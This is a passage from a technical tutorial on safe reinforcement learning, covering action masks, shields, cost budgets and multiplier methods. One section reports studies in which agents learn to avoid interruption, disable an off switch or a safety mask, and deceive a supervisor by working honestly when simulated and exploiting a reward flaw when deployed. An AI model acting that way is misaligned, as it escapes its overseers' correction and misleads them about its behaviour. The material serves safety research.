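The loss from choice-only masking has no upper limit. If the reward for waiting were −100 instead of 1, the agent would still go left. Choice-only masking is harmless when the best action in every state the agent can reach is permitted, but then the constraint doesn't reduce the agent's return and is hardly needed.

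The masked target gives the permitted actions exactly the values they have under any penalty above 2, without requiring anyone to calculate that threshold. The mask also applies to exploration. With ε = 0.1, the penalised agent crossed on 5 per cent of its visits to B, while an agent that draws its random moves from the permitted actions never crosses.

An agent that trains under choice-only masking from the start behaves less predictably than the counterexample suggests. It never crosses, so the entry for crossing keeps its initial value. If that value is 0, the value of going left settles at max(0, 1) = 1 and the agent correctly goes right. If the designer starts every entry at 5, a common way to encourage exploration, the value of going left stays at 5 and the agent keeps going left. With the masked target, the agent learns to go right from either initial value.

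### How much experience a mask saves

Kalweit and colleagues measured the saving in samples on a larger version of the same problem, a tree that gives a reward only at the end of each path. The best safe path has a reward of 2, and another safe path has a reward of 1. Every path with a reward above 2 passes through an unsafe state. The researchers varied the number of distracting branches from one to ten and counted the samples each learner needed to converge on the best safe path.

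The baseline for the masked learner was ordinary Q-learning with a reward of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. In a table, this is the strongest possible signal, because a single visit permanently sets the entry to minus infinity. The masked learner still needed 25 per cent fewer samples than the baseline with one branch and up to 90 per cent fewer with ten.

The saving grows because the penalised agent has to discover the unsafe states by entering them, and every branch adds more. The masked agent has a list of them from the start, so the experiment mostly measures the benefit of having that list. If the designer gave the penalised agent the same list, by setting the forbidden entries to minus infinity before training, the two methods would be identical, because the maximum would never select those entries. The 90 per cent figure is also specific to a tree made up mostly of unsafe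 states.

### A gap in the convergence proof

Kalweit and colleagues give their own convergence proof for a broader method that also handles limits over several steps, such as a maximum number of lane changes in ten seconds. The method alternates between computing the values of the current policy and switching to the best permitted action in every state. An action is permitted if taking it and then following the current policy leads to no violation within H steps. The set of permitted actions can therefore change whenever the policy does.

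The proof adapts the standard argument that each new policy is at least as good as the one before. It begins with the inequality

$$V^{\pi_k}(s) \;\le\; \max_{a \in M_{\pi_k}(s)} Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)$$

where π_k is the current policy and M_{π_k}(s) is the set of actions permitted under it. The inequality is certain to hold if the current policy's own action belongs to that set. But the method picked that action from the previous set, on the assumption that the agent would go on behaving as it did before. In the same operation it changed the agent's later behaviour.

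The inequality fails in a small example. An agent passes through state D and then state E. In each state it can go slow, for a reward of 0, or fast, for a reward of 2 in D and 1 in E. From any state, the agent may go fast at most once in the next two steps. Suppose the first policy always goes slow.

| Round | In D | In E | Reward | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | slow | slow | 0 | yes |
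| 1 | fast | fast | 3 | no |
| 2 and after | slow | fast | 1 | yes |

In the first round, going fast looks acceptable in D because the old policy goes slow in E, and it looks acceptable in E because nothing follows. The new policy goes fast in both states and breaks the limit. In the next round, going fast in D is no longer permitted, so the reward falls from 3 to 1, but the proof requires that the reward not fall. The policy then stops changing, and the method misses the best policy within the limit, which goes fast in D and slow in E for a reward of 2.

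The gap doesn't affect rules about single actions. Whether crossing on red is forbidden doesn't depend on what the agent does later, so M(y) stays the same throughout and Watkins and Dayan's theorem is enough. For limits over several steps, the proof doesn't establish that the method finds the best policy.

### When something else overrides the agent

Choice-only masking is one of a family of arrangements in which the agent proposes an action and something outside the agent decides what happens. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies one in which a human operator has a stop button. In its example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it in. If the robot learns from these interruptions, it comes to prefer staying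 inside, although the designer wanted the boxes fetched. In other settings, a robot might learn to disable the button.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a policy that temporarily takes over the agent, not as something the environment does. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes their aim as an agent that ends up with an equally good policy whether or not anyone interrupts it during training. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning achieves this, because its target uses the best next action regardless of what the agent does next.

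The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action, so the button can't work every time from the start. In one scheme, after n visits to a state, the agent explores with probability c/√n and the operator's interruption fails with probability c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The chance that the agent explores without being interrupted is therefore proportional to 1/n. The sum of 1/n over all visits is infinite, which is enough for every action to occur infinitely often.

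An agent that takes account of interruptions can learn to avoid a route that would be better without them. With γ = 0.5, the agent can stay in one state for a reward of 0.9 per step, worth 1.8 in total, or take a route through a second state for 1 per step, worth 2 if it is never interrupted. Interruptions in the second state force it to take an action that gives a reward of 0. Once they succeed at least half the time, the route is worth less than 1.75, so the agent stays where it is.

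An agent with a masked target does much the same when it goes right in A to avoid B, where the mask would restrict it. This is a fault only if the restriction isn't part of the task. The agent should learn to go left if a supervisor blocks crossing only during training and crossing is acceptable afterwards, but it should go right if crossing is permanently forbidden.

Masking the target also gives the agent an incentive to switch the mask off, which masking only its choices does not. Suppose A had a third action that has a reward of −0.5, switches the mask off and leads to B. An agent with a masked target would value this action at 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, prefer it to going right, and then cross. An agent trained freely and masked afterwards already values going left at 3, so it has no incentive to switch the mask off. The designer can forbid the third action too, but only if they anticipate it.

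*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the result on Q-learning to any rule that replaces an agent's actions, including rules that inspect its whole policy. Q-learning converges to the values of the unmodified problem, provided the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. A strict mask breaks this condition because the agent never executes a masked action. This is why the entry for crossing, above, kept its starting value.

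They also analysed Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the Q-value of a single next action instead of the maximum. If that action is sampled from the agent's own policy, the algorithm ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. Another version, Empirical Sarsa, uses the action the agent executed, so it accounts for overrides in later steps but not in the current one. In B the executed action is always "wait", so Empirical Sarsa learns that going left is worth 1 and goes right instead.

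Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in a small world with a supervisor. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and in each it can do the job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work pays 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting pays 1 and 3. If the agent chooses the real task, the supervisor first simulates its policy and, on seeing it exploit the flaw, forces it to abort for a reward of −3. All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended in the same policy:

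| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | real | exploits | exploits, and the supervisor aborts |
| Sarsa with its own next action | real | exploits | exploits, and the supervisor aborts |
| Sarsa with the executed next action | simulated | exploits | would exploit |
| Evolution strategies | real | works honestly | exploits |

Evolution strategies, which search for the policy that earns the most, ended up deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning's poor result arguably preferable because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious. The two algorithms that ignored the supervisor also left an off switch alone in another test, while the other two disabled it. But ignoring overrides has a drawback. In a third test, the Q-learning agent drank whisky for a small reward, after which random actions often replaced its own.

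A designer who wants Q-learning to account for an override can record each outcome under the action the agent proposed, so that the override becomes part of how the world responds. In the three-state example, a guard could turn every attempt to cross into waiting. The outcome then depends on the bookkeeping and on the target:

| Arrangement | Q(B, cross) | Q(A, left) | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
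| Free training, mask added afterwards | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Guard from the start, outcome recorded under "wait", entries start at 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Guard from the start, outcome recorded under "cross" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Masked target | not used | 1 | 2 |

The last two arrangements correspond to a distinction in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025), which studies agents with continuous actions and a safeguard that moves each unsafe action to the nearest safe one. The agent learns values for the actions it proposes if the safeguard is part of the environment, but only for the corrected actions if it is part of the policy. In the second case, the target also has to correct the next action, much as a masked target does. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable values are the same in both cases.

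The two versions differ in how they learn. Many unsafe proposals lead to the same corrected action, so the agent can't distinguish them or determine which direction to improve in, a problem the researchers call "action aliasing". They trained agents on four simulated tasks with TD3, an algorithm in which a second network picks the action. Without further changes, the environment version did clearly better on three tasks, and the policy version did slightly better on the fourth. When a term that discouraged corrections was added to each version, the policy version did as well or better, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. For A2C, an algorithm that acts at random and learns only the values of states, the two versions made identical updates.

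The worst of these difficulties come from adjusting a policy network through the safeguard, and Q-learning with a finite list of actions has no such network. Action aliasing still occurs, though. In the third row of the table above, crossing and waiting are both worth 1 in B. The agent has learned to avoid B, but not that crossing is forbidden, so if the guard failed it would have no reason to prefer waiting. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward whenever the guard intervenes would make crossing worth less than waiting.

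### Computing a shield from a model

A list of forbidden actions is enough to stop an agent from running a red light. To keep the agent out of unrecoverable states, the mask must also account for what could happen after each action, which requires a model of how the environment responds. A component that uses such a model to block actions is called a shield, an idea that Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied to reinforcement learning in 2018.

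One can run the marking procedure for the viability kernel by hand for the car approaching a wall. The first pass removes every combination of distance and speed from which the car hits the wall immediately even if it brakes, such as 1 cell away at speed 2. The second pass removes the states from which every action either hits the wall or leads to a state already removed, such as 3 cells away at speed 3. The passes continue until one removes nothing.

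The mask then permits an action only if it leads to one of the remaining states. It therefore blocks coasting when the car is 6 cells from the wall at speed 3, the move that made a crash unavoidable under the one-step rule. With d cells to the wall, this car may choose a new speed v only if v(v + 1)/2 is less than d.

If the model includes chance, the computation has to assume the worst case. A state survives only if at least one action leads to surviving states under every outcome possible in the model.

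### A mask for hypersonic flight

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) combines such a mask with a masked target. The agent flies a simulated vehicle described by its altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass. Each of its 20 actions pairs one of five angles of attack with one of four throttle settings. The episode ends if the vehicle breaks a hard limit on air pressure, structural load or heating, or if its speed leaves the range from Mach 4 to Mach 15. The vehicle also has a target region around level cruise at 35,000 metres and 2,500 metres per second, which it may leave without failing.

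Rastgoftar divides the continuous states into about ten thousand bins so that Q-learning can use a table, and picks one representative state for each bin. A program simulates one step of every action from every representative state. It keeps a bin only if some action respects the hard limits and lands in a bin it is also keeping, and it repeats this test until no more bins drop out. The mask for each remaining bin contains the actions that pass, and it applies to exploration, deliberate choices and the update targets.

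Rastgoftar reports a single flight, in which the vehicle starts with its flight-path angle outside the target region, returns to the region and stays there without breaking a hard limit. Rastgoftar doesn't report how many violations occurred during training, or compare the agent with one that has no mask or one that uses a one-step rule. The flight therefore shows that the method can work, but not how much of the safety comes from looking ahead.

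Violations remain possible because the guarantee covers only each bin's representative state, and the real vehicle is usually in a different state in the same bin. Ten thousand bins for four variables is only about ten intervals per variable, if they are evenly divided, so states in one bin can differ a good deal. The training procedure allows for violations by returning the vehicle to cruise after each one. The car example would have the same problem if one bin contained distances of both 6 and 7 cells. At speed 3 the car can safely coast from 7 cells but not from 6, so with 7 as the representative, the mask would let it coast from 6 and hit the wall.

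The method also contains a small mismatch of the kind that masked targets are meant to remove. To keep control smooth, the agent chooses only among permitted actions close to its previous one, unless there are none. The target takes its maximum over all permitted actions, so it can include the value of a sharp change of throttle that the agent won't be able to make. The result is lost reward, as with choice-only masking, rather than a violation.

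### What the mask has to get right

A masked agent is only as safe as its mask. If the designer forgets to forbid crossing, the agent goes left and crosses, because crossing earns the most reward. A penalised agent would learn that crossing is a violation, as long as something in the environment registers it. Blocking an action that should be allowed is harder to notice. If the mask wrongly blocks going right in A, the agent earns 1 instead of 2 forever and can't discover the mistake, because it never tries the blocked action. Researchers have also tried to learn masks from data, which adds estimation error to both risks.

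The agent also needs the mask for as long as it operates. Training with a masked target leaves the value for crossing at its initial number, so if the mask is removed after training, whether the agent crosses depends on that number. An agent trained with a large enough penalty has learned a low value for crossing and would wait even without a mask.

Finally, every state the agent reaches must have at least one permitted action, or the masked target takes a maximum over an empty list. The effect depends on what the program returns in that case. If it returns minus infinity, the agent avoids any action that leads there, provided it has an alternative. If it returns 0, as it would at the end of an episode, the agent may prefer the dead end in a task where every other outcome has a negative value. Rules that are each reasonable can together forbid every action. Kalweit and colleagues guard against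 this in their driving task by always counting staying in lane as safe, and by giving safety priority when rules conflict.

Looking ahead with a model ensures that the agent always has a permitted action, provided the model is correct and the agent starts in a state that the computation has not removed. If every action carries some risk of failure, however small, the computation removes every state and the mask permits no actions.

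## The case for a separate estimate of future cost

When every action carries some risk, a mask based on the worst case blocks them all, and a fixed penalty tends to make the agent either extremely cautious or extremely reckless. A designer who accepts a little harm needs to specify how much. One way is to leave harm out of the reward, have the agent learn separate values for future reward and future harm, and set a limit on the harm.

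The main argument for a separate estimate is that people often know how much harm they will accept but not how to express that harm in units of reward. An operator can decide that a delivery robot may hit something on one trip in a thousand. To set a penalty instead, the operator would have to decide how many seconds of delivery time a collision is worth, and the penalty would have to change whenever someone rescaled the reward. If every reward in the three-state example doubled, the penalty thresholds would double too, from 1 to 2 in A and from 2 to 4 in B, but a limit of one crossing in every two episodes would stay the same. Kalweit and colleagues count this independence from the reward scale as a benefit of limits, along with the freedom to judge reward and harm over different lengths of time. Someone still has to design the cost signal, but it can often be a simple count of collisions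 or crossings.

### Two values for each action

The agent keeps a second table, which holds a cost value for every state and action. After taking action a in state x, incurring cost c and arriving in y, it updates that table much as it updates its Q-values:

$$Q_c(x,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(x,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,c + \gamma\, Q_c(y,\pi(y))\,\big]$$

Here π(y) is the action that the agent's policy takes in y, and the reward table's target must use the same action. If each table used its own best next action instead, then in B the reward table would use the value of crossing, which is 3, and the cost table would use the cost of waiting, which is 0. Going left from A would then appear to earn 3 at no cost, which no policy can do. With π(y) in both targets, going left earns 3 at a cost of 1 if the agent crosses in B, or 1 at a cost of 0 if it waits.

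### The multiplier method

The best-known way to enforce a cost budget turns it back into a penalty, but the algorithm finds the size of the penalty by itself. Let J_r(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, J_c(π) its expected total cost, and d the budget. The method works with a single expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

The number λ, which is never negative, is the multiplier. The algorithm repeats two steps:

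1. It holds λ fixed and trains the agent on the reward r − λc. This is ordinary Q-learning with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. The remaining term, λd, is the same for every policy, so it has no effect on which one is best.
2. It measures the cost of the resulting policy and adjusts the multiplier with a step size β:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The multiplier λ rises while the agent exceeds its cost budget and falls while the agent stays under it. Wei, Liu and Ying (2021) point out in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that these adjustments must be paced carefully. If λ changes too often, the agent never has time to learn a good policy for any one value, and training can diverge. If λ changes too slowly, the agent spends a long time exceeding the budget or collecting too little reward.

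With a budget of zero, the multiplier can't fall, because a policy's cost is never negative. It rises with every violation until the agent stops violating the constraint. The method therefore amounts to a search for a large enough fixed penalty, and each step of the search requires at least one violation.

### The example under a budget

Suppose the agent in the three-state example may cross in at most half of its episodes, so d = 0.5. Its best policy is to go left and cross in half of the episodes, and go right in the rest, which gives an average reward of 2.5.

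A greedy agent can't find this policy at any fixed multiplier, because a fixed multiplier acts like a fixed penalty. Below 1 the agent earns 3 and breaks the budget, and above 1 it earns 2 and leaves the budget unused. With a step size of 0.6 and a multiplier that starts at 0, training goes as follows:

| Round | Multiplier | Left, then cross | Right | Choice in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | left |
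| 2 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2 | left |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2 | left |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2 | left |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2 | right |
| 6 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2 | left |
| 7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2 | right |

From round 4 on, the agent alternates between the two routes. If each round is one episode, it has crossed 52 times after 100 episodes, two more than the budget allows, and has earned 2.52 on average. The update rule keeps the excess at no more than two crossings however long training continues. As long as the multiplier never reaches zero again, its value divided by the step size equals the total excess so far, here 1.2/0.6 = 2.

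The average over training is therefore close to the best mixed policy, but no single round produces that policy. A designer who stops training and deploys the latest version gets an agent that either always crosses or never does. The multiplier is still useful as an estimate of how much reward a larger budget would add. It hovers around 1 because raising the budget by one crossing per hundred episodes would raise the average reward by 0.01.

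### Why a budget can require randomness

The problem can arise without the multiplier method. *Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis for MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (Bai, Aggarwal and Gattami, 2020) gives an even smaller example, with one state, two actions and one step. The first action earns 1 and scores −1 on the constraint, the second earns −1 and scores 1, and the average score must be at least 0. An agent that always takes the same action can meet the constraint only by taking the second, which earns −1. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin earns 0 on average and meets the constraint exactly. Any algorithm that returns only deterministic policies, as standard Q-learning does, misses this better solution.

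*Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (Zhou, Wei and Ying, 2024) builds on a result from the late 1980s that, with N budgets, some optimal policy makes at most N random decisions and is deterministic everywhere else. The proof treats the task as a linear programme whose unknowns are the probabilities of being in each state at each step and taking each action. With S states and H steps, HS equations make the probabilities consistent from one step to the next, and the budgets add N more conditions. A corner solution therefore has at most HS + N positive unknowns. If the agent can reach every state at every step, each of the HS pairs of state and step needs at least one action with positive probability, which leaves at most N extra actions to mix in. The three-state example has one budget and needs one random decision, in state A.

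The agent can also toss its coin once, before the episode, and then follow one deterministic policy throughout. Zhou and colleagues prove that a suitable mixture of such policies visits each state and action as often as a policy that tosses the coin during the episode. The choice may still matter to the people affected, because a budget of 0.5 doesn't determine which episodes contain the crossings. Giving every trip the same protection requires a different constraint. Bai and colleagues note that deterministic policies are enough for a constraint that applies at every step.

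Their own algorithm randomises only the first decision of an episode and acts greedily after that. It picks the probabilities for the first action by solving a small game in which the policy maximises the combined value and the multipliers minimise it. This approach suits the three-state example because A comes first. If a state with only one action came before A, there would be nothing to randomise at the first step, and any mixing would have to come from changes in the multiplier between episodes.

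### Triple-Q

Wei and colleagues gave a guarantee for the multiplier method when the agent has neither a model nor a simulator. Their algorithm, Triple-Q, keeps a table Q of reward values, a table C of utility values and a number Z called a virtual queue. A step with cost c, between 0 and 1, has utility 1 − c, so a budget of d over H steps becomes a requirement of at least ρ = H − d in total utility. In the three-state example, a budget of 0.5 crossings over two steps becomes a required utility of 1.5.

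At each step the agent takes the action with the highest combined value:

$$Q_h(x,a) + \frac{Z}{\eta}\,C_h(x,a)$$

The subscript h is the step number, which is included because the best action can depend on how much of the episode is left. Z/η acts as the multiplier, where η is K^0.2 and K is the total number of episodes.

After each step, the algorithm updates both tables using the values of the action the agent actually takes next. It also adds a bonus to both tables, larger for actions the agent has rarely tried, to encourage the agent to explore. In the utility table, this bonus makes untested actions look safer than the data justify.

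The algorithm divides training into frames of K^0.6 episodes and adjusts the queue only at the end of each frame. With 100,000 episodes, that gives 100 frames of 1,000 episodes each. The adjustment is

$$Z \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; Z + \rho + \epsilon - \bar W\big)$$

where W̄ is the average estimated utility of the episodes in the frame. The name comes from the theory of waiting lines: required utility joins the queue, delivered utility leaves it, and Z is the backlog. The margin ε asks for slightly more utility than the designer did, to make up for errors in the estimates. The visit counts, which set the learning rate, restart with each frame so that the tables can adapt to the new multiplier.

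The guarantee concerns regret, the total reward the agent loses over training compared with the best policy that satisfies the budget. For S states and A actions, regret grows no faster than

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\,H^4\sqrt{SA}\;K^{4/5}\right)$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The slack δ is the amount by which at least one policy exceeds the required utility. Because regret grows more slowly than K, the average loss per episode shrinks, but only in proportion to K^−0.2. Halving the bound on it takes 32 times as many episodes.

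Triple-Q also achieves zero violation once training is long enough, and Wei and colleagues say exactly how long:

$$K \;\ge\; \left(\frac{16\sqrt{S A H^6\,\iota^3}}{\delta}\right)^{5}$$

with ι = 128 log(√(2SAH)·K). Take a tiny problem with two states, two actions, ten steps and a slack of 0.1. Even with ι set to 1, the expression in brackets is 16 × 2,000/0.1 = 320,000, and its fifth power is about 3.4 × 10^27. At a billion episodes a second, that would take about 100 billion years. With the true value of ι, the number of episodes is around 10^59.

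The formula for the margin explains the size of these numbers. Wei and colleagues set

$$\epsilon = \frac{8\sqrt{SAH^6\iota^3}}{K^{0.2}}$$

so the condition on K is the same as requiring ε to be at most half the slack. In the tiny problem with a million episodes, and again with ι set to 1, the margin comes to about 1,000, although no ten-step episode can deliver a utility above 10. Anyone who runs the algorithm for a practical number of episodes has to choose a much smaller margin, and the theorem then no longer applies. The regret bound isn't informative at the start of its range either. At the smallest K the theorem allows, it limits the average loss per episode to 13/16 of the largest reward an episode can pay. The bounds may well be loose, so none of this means that the algorithm itself learns so slowly.

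The guarantee also requires positive slack, so it doesn't cover a budget of zero. And "zero violation" refers to the sum over all episodes, so caution in some can offset excess in others. With a budget of 0.5, an agent that crosses in each of its first 1,000 episodes and in none of the next 1,000 has zero violation. Bai and colleagues use a stricter measure that adds up each episode's shortfall without subtracting surpluses. Their bounds over T steps are of order T^(1/2+g) for regret and T^(1−g/2) for violations, where the designer picks g between 0 and 1/2. A larger g tightens the bound on violations but loosens the one on regret. For example, g = 1/4 gives T^0.75 for regret and T^0.875 for violations.

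Zhou and colleagues point out that Triple-Q never converges to one policy, for the same reason that the agent in the table above keeps switching routes. To reproduce its average performance, the designer would have to store every policy from training and pick one at random for each episode. Their algorithm, PRI, first runs Triple-Q repeatedly to find which actions the best policy does not need. It then learns how to mix the few deterministic policies that remain, and converts the mixture into a single policy. On problems they call well separated, PRI's regret is of order H√K, apart from logarithmic factors, with zero violation. Each Triple-Q run lasts only K^0.25 episodes, but if those runs must meet Triple-Q's own condition, the tiny problem above would need more than 10^108 episodes in total.

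### A multiplier inside a deep Q-network

A deep Q-network can take a multiplier with hardly any change. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train such networks to allocate radio channels and steer drones. For a single cost budget, their target is

$$r - \lambda\,\big(c - (1-\gamma)\,d\big) + \gamma \max_b Q(y,b)$$

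The term (1 − γ)d gives each step an equal allowance from the budget d. The discounts 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the discounted allowances add up to d. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 5, each step has an allowance of 0.05, and the agent loses reward only for the cost above it.

This subtraction, which Peng and colleagues call imperative, can't change which action is best in a task that never ends, because it adds the same amount, λd, to every Q-value. It can matter when episodes vary in length, because each extra step adds another λ(1 − γ)d of reward, which creates a small incentive to prolong the episode.

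The network updates at every step, while the multiplier updates only once per episode and with a much smaller step size. The replay buffer stores costs separately from rewards, so the algorithm can apply the current multiplier to old experiences. This design is simpler than Triple-Q because it has one set of penalised Q-values instead of two tables. However, the network has to relearn its values whenever the multiplier changes, and it doesn't output a separate estimate of how much harm the agent will cause.

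For limits that must hold at every step, Peng and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the square of the excess, filter out discrete choices that can't satisfy the limits, and use a separate shield to avoid collisions. They report near-zero violation rates for drone swarms and emergency networks, but that result can't be credited to the multiplier alone because they also used these other safeguards.

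### Turning a cost value into a mask

An agent with a separate cost value can also enforce a limit without any multiplier. It permits only the actions whose cost value is within the limit,

$$M_c(x) = \{\,a : Q_c(x,a) \le d\,\}$$

and takes the permitted action with the highest Q-value. This is a mask learned from experience, and it can restrict the target as well as the choice. In the three-state example with a limit of 0.5, crossing has a cost value of 1 and the mask blocks it. With a masked target, the agent then goes right and earns 2, as before. The policy is deterministic, so it forgoes the extra 0.5 that a mixture would earn, but it also never switches back and forth.

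No one has to write the mask in advance, but the agent must learn it by causing harm. If all cost values start at 0, the mask permits crossing until the agent has crossed often enough to raise the entry above the limit. Errors in the cost values create a more serious problem, discussed in a later section.

A limit on every state is also stricter than a budget for the whole episode. Suppose the limit is 0.1, and an action leads, one time in ten, to a state where even the safest option has an expected cost of 0.5. The action's expected cost is 0.05, which is within the limit. But if the agent reaches that state, no action meets the limit, and the agent needs a fallback rule, such as taking the action with the lowest cost value.

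### What the cost value measures

The cost value doesn't have to be a discounted sum. The car from the first section shows how much the definition matters. It is 6 cells from a wall and moving at speed 3. It can coast or brake now, and it brakes at every later step. It hits the wall on its third move if it coasts now, but stops 3 cells short if it brakes.

| What the value measures | Target of the update | Coast | Brake |
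|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted cost, γ = 0.9 | cost now + γ × next value | 0.81 | 0 |
| Cost over the next 2 steps | cost now + next value with 1 step left | 0 | 0 |
| Cost over the next 3 steps | cost now + next value with 2 steps left | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of failure | 1 on failure, otherwise the next value | 1 | 0 |
| Worst moment ahead (cells to the wall) | the smaller of the distance now and the next value | 0 | 3 |

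With the discounted sum, a limit of 0.05 would permit an action that causes a crash 30 steps later, because the discounted cost of that crash is only 0.04.

Kalweit and colleagues avoid discounting by counting cost over a fixed number of steps. They keep a separate estimate for each horizon h from 1 to H. The training target for the one-step estimate is the immediate cost. For each longer horizon, the target is the immediate cost plus the estimate for h − 1 steps at the next state. Limits on these estimates are easy to interpret. Their lane-changing agent acts every two seconds, and its expected number of lane changes over the next five steps, or ten seconds, must be at most two. With a discounted sum, a designer would have to find a discount factor and a threshold that together produce the same limit. Kalweit and colleagues also tried a rule that permits optional lane changes only if the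 expected gain in speed over ten seconds is above 0.25 metres per second, and it led to the same behaviour. The drawback of a fixed horizon is that it leaves out later costs. In the second row of the table, a limit on the next two steps misses a crash on the third.

An agent can estimate its probability of failure without a horizon or discounting, provided that failure ends the episode. It can also estimate this probability for the most cautious behaviour from the next state onwards instead of for its own policy, as Fatemi and colleagues did in their 2019 work on dead ends, their term for unrecoverable states. The estimate then doesn't depend on what the agent does for reward, so the mask stays fixed as the policy improves. But this estimate measures whether the agent *could* still avoid failure. Suppose every step offers a choice between a perfectly safe action and a more rewarding one with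 a 5 per cent risk of immediate failure. A limit of 5 per cent permits the risky action each time, and an agent that takes it for 20 steps in a row fails with a probability of 64 per cent.

The measure in the last row of the table is how close the agent will come to failure at the worst moment ahead. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) use it to build a learned mask in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*. Their safety signal m is positive while the agent obeys its rules and negative when it breaks them, and the mask permits an action if the lowest expected value of m from then on is above 0. They argue that the agent doesn't need to estimate a sum of costs to be safe. It only has to know whether a violation lies ahead, which is easier to learn than how many there will be, and zero is a natural threshold in every task.

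Their update, which they take from work by Fisac and colleagues in 2019, has the target

$$\gamma_c \min\{\,m,\; Q_m(y,\pi(y))\,\} + (1-\gamma_c)\,m$$

where γ_c starts below 1 and approaches it during training. The reason for γ_c is easiest to see in a state that leads only to itself and has a margin of 1. Without γ_c, the update would leave any value below 1 unchanged, because the minimum of 1 and that value is the value itself. A state that the agent wrongly believed to be unsafe would then stay that way. With γ_c below 1, only the correct value of 1 is stable.

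The mask depends on the policy, so a new policy might take only permitted actions and still break the limit, as in the earlier example of an agent that could go fast only once in two steps. The convergence proof by Manganaris and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the set of permitted actions stays fixed while the reward values settle. In a deterministic environment, however, a new policy can't break a limit on the worst moment this way. If an action is permitted, the old policy is safe from the next state, so at least one action is permitted there too. A new policy that always takes permitted actions therefore stays safe at every step.

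When outcomes are random, the limit applies to the average of each episode's worst safety margin, so wide margins in some episodes can offset violations in others. If the worst margin is 0.5 in nine episodes out of ten and −1, a violation, in the tenth, the average is 0.35 and the action passes.

Manganaris and colleagues tested their method on three simulated robots with five tasks. In three of the tasks, the robot had to reach its goals while staying out of a forbidden region, and it succeeded in 60 to 100 per cent of episodes, depending on the robot and the task. Two earlier methods, one that ended the episode at a violation and one that subtracted 1,000 from the reward, never exceeded 15 per cent on these tasks. Much of the difference probably comes from a technique that lets the agent learn from failed attempts to reach a goal. Without it, their method's average success over four of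 the five tasks fell from 91.5 to 12.9 per cent.

A more direct comparison changed only one thing, replacing the worst moment with a discounted sum of costs. On the tasks with a forbidden region, success fell from 75.4 to 4.6 per cent, even with the best of four cost limits. Success required both staying safe and reaching the goals, so the agent with summed costs may have failed partly because it was too cautious to move. The researchers also trained an agent to choose among six directions for a robot arm's gripper. It succeeded in all 16 simulated trials, and they then ran it on a real arm in a storage cabinet.

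### Keeping the running cost in the state

The fast-and-slow example causes trouble because the agent cannot tell, when it reaches state E, whether it already went fast in D. If the state also records the number of fast moves so far, the rule becomes an ordinary mask that allows the agent to go fast in E only if the count is zero. Q-learning with a masked target then finds the policy that the earlier method missed, fast in D and slow in E, for a reward of 2.

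Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, add the running cost to the state but use a penalty instead of a mask. An episode that stays within the budget incurs no penalty. Once the total cost exceeds the budget, the agent loses λ times the total so far, and then λ times each further cost. They argue that this assigns blame more precisely than a multiplier, which penalizes every episode for its cost whether or not it exceeds the budget.

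The example from Jiang and colleagues has a budget of 4 and two kinds of route: high-cost routes with a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and low-cost routes with a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. A multiplier must exceed 2.5 to make the low-cost routes preferable, because it penalizes both kinds and their costs differ by only 2. If only the routes over budget are penalized, a penalty above 1 is enough. Jiang and colleagues report values of 2.6 and 1.1, at which both methods give the same policy. They required every route to have a probability of at least 0.1, so the agent takes the two high-cost routes a fifth of the time and gets an average reward of 4. (They give its expected cost as 3.8, but it works out to 3.4 from these numbers.) If the budget applies to the average cost, as in their main problem, neither method finds the best policy. An agent that divides its episodes equally between the two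 kinds of route has an expected cost of exactly 4 and an average reward of 5.5.

Their main theorem has the same limitation. It gives a threshold for λ above which the best policy keeps its expected cost within the budget, but it doesn't show that this policy earns the most reward possible. In the three-state example with a budget of 0.5, a single crossing exceeds the budget, so the penalty acts like a fixed one and can't produce the best mixture. The threshold can also be infinite. Its denominator is the gap between the budget and the highest expected cost a policy can accumulate from episodes within the budget, and that gap is zero whenever some policy always has a cost exactly equal to the budget.

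The method suits limits on individual episodes better. Jiang and colleagues show that, with small changes to the penalty, it can cap the probability that an episode exceeds its cost budget, or the average amount by which episodes exceed it. A fleet operator may care more about either of these than about average cost.

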